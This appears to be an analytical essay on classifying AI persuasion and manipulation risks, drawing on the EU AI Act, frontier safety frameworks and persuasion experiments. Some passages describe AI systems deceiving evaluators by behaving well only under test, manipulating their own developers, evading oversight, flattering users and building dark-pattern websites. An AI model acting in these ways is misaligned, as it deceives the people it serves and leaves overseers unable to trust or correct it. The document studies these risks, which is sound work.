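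A tutor that explains fractions to a child is clearly mind-directed, although this awkwardly puts it in the same category as a swindler. A chemistry tutor is harder to classify. Its explanation is mind-directed because it succeeds if the pupil understands it, but the same explanation is environment-directed when given to someone who has a laboratory and plans to use it there. Because the transcripts could be identical, evaluators might not be able to tell which case they were reading.

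Finally, suppose a coding agent builds a subscription website with a large, bright sign-up button and a cancellation link hidden four pages deep. Designs like this, which trick people into choices they didn't mean to make, are called dark patterns. The agent sends code to a server and never talks to the visitors. An evaluator could classify this as programming, based on the type of work, or as persuasion, based on its purpose. Purpose seems the better guide, since the link is hidden only to affect what people do. But no test of how the model talks to people would reveal this ability.

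### Recipient, effect or bypassed reasoning

Evaluators could try to settle these cases by what receives the output first, what effect someone intends, or whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning.

| Case | First recipient | Intended effect | Bypasses reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | Person | On minds | Sometimes |
| Deepfake posted for others | Person who ordered it | On minds | Yes, if viewers are fooled |
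| Laboratory instructions | Person | On the environment, judged by what must go right | No |
| Flattering coding assistant | Machine for the code, person for the compliments | On the environment; the flattery may be unintended | The flattery does |
| Tutor | Person | On minds | Usually not |
| Website that steers choices | Machine | On minds | Often |

Classifying a capability by the first recipient of the model's output is the easiest approach to check, because an evaluator can identify the recipient from a log. But it groups laboratory instructions with swindling, since both go first to a person, and the manipulative website with ordinary programming, since both go first to a machine. A developer could also move a capability from one tier to the other by adding or removing a tool. If a model prints malicious code for the user to copy, the first recipient is a person, but if the model runs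 the code with a tool, the first recipient is a machine.

Classifying capabilities by their intended effect gives more sensible answers. The deepfake and the website count as attempts to influence people, and adding the rule about what has to go right makes it possible to classify the laboratory instructions too. But evaluators have to know what somebody was trying to do, which is often unclear for a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

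The third criterion has a longer history in legal philosophy. Doctors need a patient's consent before a medical procedure, and lawyers often explain this by a right to bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) discuss whether the law should recognise a similar right to mental integrity, and credit a seminal article, "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. Bublitz and Merkel argued that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but protects minds only piecemeal. They proposed a right to mental self-determination, including freedom from severe interference by the state or other people, and a corresponding new criminal offence.

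Such a right can't forbid every influence, since people constantly change each other's minds. Bublitz and Merkel therefore distinguished direct interventions from indirect ones. A direct intervention, such as a drug or electrical stimulation, acts on the brain itself. An indirect one, such as a speech or a picture, reaches the person through the senses, and the mind has to process it. Direct interventions are generally harder to justify, because they give the person less chance to consider and reject the influence.

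The distinction between direct and indirect influence does little to sort AI capabilities, because nearly everything a chatbot does is indirect. Tutoring and fraud, for example, both work through text. But the distinction does reveal a gap in the mind/environment axis. A system that designed a drug to make people obedient would count as environment-directed, because its output is a chemical and it doesn't talk to anyone. Yet its target would be the mind, and people who took the drug would have less defence against it than against any argument.

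A common objection is that the route into the mind doesn't matter. A pill for depression may help someone think a decision through, while an image flashed too quickly to notice enters through the eyes but gives the viewer nothing to think about. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas instead defends a right against actions that significantly alter someone's mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. He argues for this right partly from examples of influence that seem wrong, and partly from the idea that people own themselves and therefore own their minds.

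If the coding assistant's compliments make the programmer confident in the code, their influence is insensitive to reasons, because they would have had the same effect on bad code. By contrast, a pupil who believes a theorem because of a tutor's proof should become less confident if someone finds a gap in the proof.

A major advantage of this criterion is that it excludes tutors. But it divides the mind-directed capabilities in two instead of separating minds from the environment, and people are likely to disagree about the division. El-Sayed and colleagues have already conceded this about rational persuasion and manipulation. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no dataset that labelled examples as one or the other, and planned to build one from roughly 1,000 comments of each kind from an online debating forum. Kong's research team would label the comments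 itself, after tutorial sessions and a pilot test, because the judgement was too complex and nuanced to give to others. If trained researchers need this much preparation to judge single comments, evaluators will find it even harder to judge months of conversation with an AI companion.

The criterion would also miss Binder's persuader, who relies on true evidence and good reasons.

### How the EU AI Act draws the line

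European legislators have tried to write a version of this line into law. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that are banned outright. The first two, in points (a) and (b), are manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission's original proposal mentioned only "subliminal techniques". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament.

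The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a non-binding interpretation from February 2025, breaks point (a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
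4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Its conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm are similar to those in point (a), but it doesn't require showing that someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Commission assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. Loneliness doesn't qualify as a vulnerability under point (b), since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under point (a). This distinction affects companion products, which are also subject to separate rules.

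Article 5 therefore combines a version of the third criterion with a threshold of harm, which gives fairly clear answers to some of the hard cases. The European Commission treats recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and follows preferences that users can control, but as manipulation if it steers people with imperceptible images. Dark patterns count as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. Children's learning software is normally outside the ban, and even a language course that uses subliminal techniques is acceptable if its users know about them and freely agree.

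Under the Commission's position on flattery, a system can break the rule without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from the approval they won from people rating its answers. Manipulation doesn't count if it is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines also class a system as deceptive if it recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. Such a system deceives its evaluators, and the behaviour it hides from them could be anything, including an attack on a computer network.

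Accurate laboratory instructions seem to fall outside point (a), even if many people could die as a result. The ban covers physical harm to third parties, so it can apply to a chatbot that incites someone to violence. But a novice who asks how to grow a virus and gets a correct answer has already made the decision, and no manipulative technique has distorted it. This is consistent with treating the instructions as environment-directed, and it shows that a rule about manipulation can't replace a rule about weapons.

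The Commission lists security training that sends employees simulated phishing messages among its examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm. These messages may exploit the same biases as a criminal's phishing email and fool the reader just as thoroughly. The only relevant difference is the harm that follows, so Article 5 separates the two by their consequences, while the mind/environment axis would group them together.

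Critics mostly think the ban is too narrow. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that the harm requirement created loopholes, because harm can build up without any single event serious enough to count. It pointed out that the law on violence between partners increasingly looks at the underlying pattern of a relationship. It also objected that the draft left out harm arising from how a system interacts with its users as a group, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. The final text partly meets these criticisms by covering harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which looks at chatbots, still expects significant harm to be hard to prove.

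In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) makes the more fundamental criticism that European law rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will, and that the ban therefore misses a wide range of manipulative practices. If she is right, the same problem affects any tier defined by whether a system bypasses people's reasoning. When people seldom decide by weighing reasons, an evaluator has no clear baseline for measuring how much a system has distorted their decisions.

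Some early readers worried that the EU's draft AI Act might ban too much. In 2021, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* asked whether the draft might require a ban on Facebook if addiction to social media counted as psychological harm. It described this as unlikely to be what the legislators meant, but asked for the scope to be made clearer. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed definitions for several terms, including deceptive, subliminal and purposefully manipulative techniques. The European Commission acknowledges that the final Act defines none of these three, nor "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm". The Commission offers its own readings and says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual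 turnover, whichever is higher.

The Bundesnetzagentur says that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. This is reasonable for a regulator, who can look at a particular product and the people it has affected. A developer assigning risk tiers has to decide earlier, before knowing who will use the model or what for. Article 5 doesn't help much with that decision. The Act generally exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, and the Commission says that developers are free to experiment at that stage with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product.

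The newest bans in Article 5 are easier to apply because they name the prohibited content, so an inspector doesn't have to decide whether anyone's reasoning was bypassed. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that an amending law adopted in July 2026 added two paragraphs of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the resulting ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It would be hard to define prohibited persuasion by its content, because a tutor, a campaigner and a swindler might all send the same message.

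## Do existing safety frameworks use this line?

None of the main safety frameworks sorts capabilities by whether they act on minds or on the environment. Developers mostly choose what to track by how much harm a capability could do, how quickly the harm would arrive and whether they can test for it. In practice, these criteria favour tracking capabilities that act on the environment. Nearly every framework has thresholds for weapons or hacking, but few have one for persuasion, and OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold.

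### How OpenAI tracked persuasion, then stopped

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, to track catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. It covered four kinds of capability: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI graded each one as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, the upper three grades were roughly these:

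- Medium: the model's content is about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a news article.
- High: the model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone who can shift opinion across a whole nation.
- Critical: the model can get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own natural interest.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical. The same rules applied to persuasion and biological weapons, so a model with the influence of a great national politician couldn't be released, even if it couldn't help terrorists build weapons.

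OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, after sixteen months. Its recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A medium rating had never blocked a release, so the change didn't free any particular model for release, but OpenAI would no longer check whether the next model had reached high.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including on the system itself). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat,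 for example by helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

All three tracked categories in OpenAI's current framework are environment-directed, if help with a weapon counts as environment-directed because its success depends on whether the weapon works. The framework therefore comes close to the mind/environment line but reverses the ranking, giving the strictest treatment to capabilities that act on software and organisms. This split looks like a by-product of other choices, because OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked group, and those are clearly not mind-directed.

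OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category didn't fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital media, and to its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, lists the category's replacements: the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

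These measures are reasonable, but they don't do what a capability threshold does. A threshold makes the safeguards depend on what the model can do, while a usage policy stays the same however persuasive the model is. A usage policy also can't restrain someone who steals the model, whereas the High threshold requires OpenAI to protect it from theft. A record of where a video came from may expose a deepfake, but it doesn't protect a person who knows they are talking to an AI and finds it convincing anyway.

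### Does persuasion meet OpenAI's five criteria?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI hasn't said which of these criteria persuasion fails.

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. Suppose a militia in a country close to civil war uses AI to hold private conversations with a million young men, and convinces many of them that their neighbours are about to attack. Radio stations spread messages of this kind in Rwanda in 1994, during a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The killers also had weapons and organisers, so persuasion was only part of the cause. But persuasion still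 seems to meet OpenAI's test, which requires a causal pathway and not a sufficient cause.

OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if nobody could have produced it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same kind of perpetrator. AI persuasion probably meets this criterion, even though the Rwandan broadcasters did not need AI. In 2021 a government could pay thousands of people to hold private conversations, but a group of ten could not. Barnes made the same point in calling personal attention the main bottleneck on human persuasion. Cyberattacks also existed long before 2021, and they qualify on the same basis.

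The severity criterion doesn't directly count the danger most people have in mind, which is harm to democracy. OpenAI worried in 2023 that very persuasive models could cause such harm, but a stolen election is neither a death nor a financial loss, so it counts only through its consequences. Persuasion could still meet the criterion by causing large financial losses. AI-run fraud that took $1,000 from each of 200 million people would cost $200 billion. A manipulated election that led to a disastrous economic policy could cost a large country even more, although it would be very hard to prove that persuasion had decided the result. OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model here, so persuasion arguably meets the criterion, though by a smaller margin than a pandemic.

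Persuasion does worse on measurability. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for the severe harm itself, and an opinion survey is only loosely linked to a massacre or a financial crisis. OpenAI's biology tests have a closer link. They divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the release, and check whether the model can help with the sensitive parts of each. There is no agreed list of stages for using persuasion to turn a country against itself.

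The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet. Severe harm has to be felt as soon as it happens, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Most persuasion is slow, and other people can answer back while it is going on. Voters can remove a government they were tricked into electing. Linch makes the best argument on the other side, that persuasion could damage people's ability to correct their mistakes, so these remedies could fail when needed. That is possible but speculative, and a company that wanted clear cases could reasonably leave it out.

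So persuasion most likely fails on measurability and on the last criterion, and OpenAI's decision is defensible by its own criteria. The case for it is weaker because OpenAI did include AI self-improvement, which it describes as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with severe, hard-to-predict consequences and calls "potentially irremediable". This harm is also indirect, since faster research produces new capabilities, which then develop faster than people can oversee them. If that argument is enough to include self-improvement, it isn't obvious why a similar one fails for persuasion. Perhaps the difference is that a company can observe its own research speeding up but not a country's judgement getting worse.

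### Where persuasion might have gone instead

OpenAI could have kept persuasion in its framework even though it failed the criteria for tracking. It created a second group, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. Some belong there because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others don't cause harm directly but could undermine the safeguards against other harms. Persuasion fits both descriptions, especially the second, since many safeguards end with a person deciding whether to approve an action.

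A capability can also be hard to measure and still be included in OpenAI's framework. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a Research Category, even though OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

This is the strongest part of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive" and reports that the company's own o3 model, when asked to evaluate the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that other teams at OpenAI can handle the medium-level risks. But he doesn't see how a societal response could cope with a model at the old critical level, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything. He thinks even the high level is too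 dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others. He says a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems", which is what a preparedness framework is for.

Mowshowitz is right that waiting has a drawback. Companies use a framework partly to decide when to start preparing, and a company that has stopped measuring won't know when to start. But his argument depends on whether anything like the critical level is achievable, and the sceptical case about persuasion through text gives some reason to doubt that it is. His objection would be stronger if it were based on the high level, which some people have reached.

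Other critics worried more about ordinary users than about superhuman persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who considered the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion could be very dangerous to particular groups, such as children or people who know little about AI. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and saw a shift from treating persuasion as a core risk to leaving it to regulators and the company's ordinary policies.

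Radsch's objection doesn't really answer OpenAI's argument, since the company had restricted the framework to catastrophes and never claimed that smaller harms were unimportant. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI cited that focus on catastrophic risks when she explained the change to Axios. But the objection does draw attention to the harms that a threshold of thousands of deaths leaves to other policies. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18 among its ordinary safety tests, beside those on eating disorders and gore. OpenAI trains the model not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. It reports that Astra did better than the previous model, but the framework sets no level of emotional influence at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

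OpenAI's framework still covers persuasion in two places, both times as a means to something else. One Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another, Undermining Safeguards, includes deception by the model itself. If a model has High or Critical capabilities in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own initiative. OpenAI would therefore examine a model's ability to trick a clerk into opening a file because of the harm to the computer, but would deal with the use of the same skill to change the clerk's vote under its usage policy.

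### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google added harmful manipulation to its own. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it as one of three areas of misuse, along with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

Google builds the framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change has to happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, so a single viral image wouldn't count. It also has to be reasonable to expect the change to cause harm on a severe scale, beyond what people could do without generative AI.

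The threshold depends on how much the model changes people and what harm follows, whatever the method. A model that persuaded millions of people to change their toothpaste would be nowhere near it. Despite its name, the threshold doesn't require manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense, so it could in principle cover Binder's persuader, who says only true things.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk has barely begun. Google would still have to develop safeguards, test them and present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached the threshold.

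Google also recommends a level of security for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, to stop anyone stealing or tampering with the model. Manipulation gets level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus extra measures, such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team, against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The first thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks get the same level. The stricter levels, 3 and 4, are for models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research.

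The three misuse thresholds end up at the same level for different reasons:

| Threshold | Reason for strong security | Reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Some of these threats are hard to defend against | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyberattacks | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences can improve, and society can adapt |
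| Harmful manipulation | None specific to manipulation | The harm would come more slowly, and society can defend itself |

Speed and social defences are also why persuasion fits OpenAI's fifth criterion poorly. Google and OpenAI seem to agree on the facts but differ on what to do about them. OpenAI took persuasion off its list, while Google kept it on and moderated the response. The advantage of Google's approach is that somebody has to keep testing for persuasion. Its weakness is that nobody knows how strong the social defences are, because they developed against human persuaders, who are expensive and get tired.

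In April 2026 Google added a set of lower warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and another covers a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. Manipulation doesn't have one, so a model that could do moderate harm by manipulating people would still be below every threshold. Cyber doesn't have one either, which suggests that Google was not drawing a line between minds and the environment. Google says it may add more of these levels as its understanding of the threats improves.

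The threshold also has a gap. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm other people, and it requires safeguards against misuse only before a model's external release. Linch and others worry instead about a model that manipulates its own developers. Google partly covers this under its stealth level, which concerns whether a model can get around basic oversight and could seriously undermine human control. A model at that level gets regular risk assessments that cover high-risk internal uses. Google therefore also divides mind-directed capabilities, according to whether the manipulator is a person using the model or the model itself.

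### Other developers

Most other companies have no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic gave the clearest explanation in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but said the capability wasn't yet well enough understood to include in its commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that focus on weapons, hacking and AI autonomy. The main exception outside Google is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

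| Framework | What it sets thresholds for | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | No threshold |
| Meta (2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No threshold |
| Microsoft (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | No threshold |
| Amazon (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No threshold |
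| xAI (August 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No threshold, but a limit on dishonesty |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, several kinds of loss of control | A category of its own, with an early-warning line and a red line |

xAI's limit comes from MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it has otherwise indicated is true. The company said that it would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. This is an undemanding standard, and it measures a tendency more than an ability. It is still a numerical limit on a mind-directed behaviour, which the other American companies in the table don't have.

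The pattern in the table may come from companies copying one another as much as from their own analysis. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and Google lists its competitors' frameworks among the influences on its own. Once a few companies settle on weapons, hacking and autonomy, the others can easily adopt the same list. So although most of them leave out persuasion, there is less reason than it seems to conclude that many teams have studied it and judged it less dangerous.

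### European rules and OpenAI's second framework

European rules have since put manipulation back on the list for companies that had left it off. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. It is separate from the bans in Article 5. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

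The Code describes the last of these, manipulation, as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, it counts damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as a harm in its own right, which makes the severity question much easier to answer. The Code doesn't rank manipulation above or below the other three risks, so it supports a separate tier no more than Google's framework does.

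OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Because it signed, OpenAI had to produce a document that covered manipulation, a year after it had stopped tracking persuasion. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves to meet a Californian law on frontier AI. This second framework sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples.

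OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. It has three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with a description and examples for every tier. Manipulation gets a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Under the Code, signatories are supposed to define measurable tiers for the risks it names, and a paragraph without any tiers does not seem to do that.

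OpenAI's argument for this is that monitoring after release is the best way to deal with many risks from manipulation, such as influence operations, and that testing the model beforehand is less useful. The argument has some merit, because a foreign agent is usually identified by a pattern across many accounts, which no test of the model would show. In Kalla's experiment, persuasion in a compulsory conversation was also far stronger than covert persuasion in ordinary use, which is another reason to distrust tests before release.

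But monitoring starts after a model is released, so it can't inform the decision to release it. It also works best against campaigns that leave a trace in the company's logs. If a model gave millions of people slightly slanted advice without any campaign behind it, there would be no suspicious accounts to find. It would be sensible to do both, as OpenAI already does for cyberattacks.

The second framework also splits mind-directed acts across different headings. It puts election interference under manipulation. Extortion by an AI system acting on its own, which works entirely by frightening someone, comes under loss of control, as does a model's ability to deceive its evaluators. An official who wanted to know how OpenAI manages everything its models can do to people's minds would have to look under several headings.

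When OpenAI (2026) published its second framework, it described the original Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the revision a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

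OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes plans for monitoring, alignment and the security of the systems in which the company trains its models, but not for persuasion. The revised framework does not seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but no new framework by 9 November. The 2025 criteria therefore stand for now. The company is revising them because of a failure involving environment-directed capabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return.

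### How developers test for persuasion

The companies have tested their models' persuasiveness in several ways, and the tests help explain why so few have set a threshold. OpenAI's best-known test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had its models reply to existing posts. Human raters then judged how persuasive the models' and forum members' replies were, without knowing which were which. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one.

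In tests that OpenAI published in late 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI treated the 95th as the start of clearly superhuman performance. At the 85th percentile, a model's reply would beat a Reddit commenter's about 85 times in 100. The percentiles compare models only with these commenters, so a very good amateur debater might reach the 95th without being anything like a country-wide change agent. The raters also judged only single written replies, so the tests didn't measure what a model might achieve in a back-and-forth conversation.

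OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o had come closer to measuring real persuasion. OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chats with articles by professional writers, and found that the AI was not more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. On this basis, it rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium. It then tested the model's voice with more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race wasn't close. The AI's recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared. A test without this follow-up would have made the model look much more dangerous.

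Anthropic ran a similar comparison in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). It asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument for it written by a person or a model, and asked again. Each generation of the company's Claude models was more persuasive than the last, and Claude 3 Opus was statistically indistinguishable from the human writers. Anthropic chose less polarised topics because people seldom change their minds about more polarised ones, so the results are weak evidence about elections.

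Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini 3 Pro, by Akbulut and colleagues, come closest to testing a framework's own threshold. They covered areas where bad decisions have serious consequences, and found that the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers told it to manipulate them. The effects differed by topic and by country. This makes a single threshold hard to apply, because a model might be over it for financial advice in one country and well under it for health advice in another. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for manipulation.

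That judgement requires a considerable leap from the experimental results. An experiment can show that a model changed people's answers or got them to risk a small sum of money, but Google's threshold refers to harm on a severe scale, which no ethical experiment could produce. The problem is milder in biology, where testers can't release a virus but can check whether each step of a protocol would work.

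*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether many models could change the opinions of human participants in conversation and the answers of other models. Most of them influenced people effectively enough to fall in the yellow zone for persuasion, between the early-warning line and the red line. None crossed the early-warning line for cyberattacks. On this framework's scale, persuasion was the more advanced danger of the two in mid-2025. But the laboratory drew the lines for each risk separately, so a yellow result for persuasion doesn't necessarily mean as much harm as a yellow result for cyberattacks.

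A developer can run thousands of tests between models overnight for every new version, without recruiting participants or risking leaving them with false beliefs. OpenAI used a similar test, a game called MakeMePay, in which one model played a con artist and tried to get a donation out of another. But a language model may give in because its training has made it agreeable, and unlike a person, it has no savings to lose and no friends to warn it. A rising score shows that models are getting better at persuading other models. A developer would still need human participants to find out whether they are also getting better at persuading people.

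## How well do AI systems persuade in controlled experiments?

Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments on whether AI systems can change people's minds, some with tens of thousands of participants. Current systems clearly can, at least in a short written conversation, and the best now do it better than skilled humans. The experiments also explain fairly well why these systems are persuasive, which matters for the mind/environment axis because it bears on whether persuasion is a distinct ability.

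### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can make people more favourable to new nuclear power stations. They recruit 200 people and ask each one to rate the idea from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that argues for nuclear power and half to one that talks about films, and afterwards ask everyone to rate the idea again.

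If both groups start with an average of 50, and the nuclear group ends at 62 and the film group at 52, the effect of the persuasion is 10 percentage points. This is the nuclear group's 12-point rise minus the 2 points that the film group rose without hearing any arguments, perhaps because the questions themselves got people thinking. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much to begin with, so the researchers can attribute the 10-point difference to the conversation.

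A 10-point effect is a difference between averages, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 50 points and the rest not at all. The effect also doesn't show how long the change lasts, so many researchers contact people again later. If the averages a month later were 56 and 52, 4 of the 10 points would be left.

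### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. It covers four studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the studies, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a human or a leading AI model. The researchers didn't tell them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

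To find strong human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited the best back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

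| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average, around 5 more than the debaters and canvassers did. The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single study, in which the AI did slightly better than its overall average. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually in the first two studies, and the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average. Among people who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

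Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

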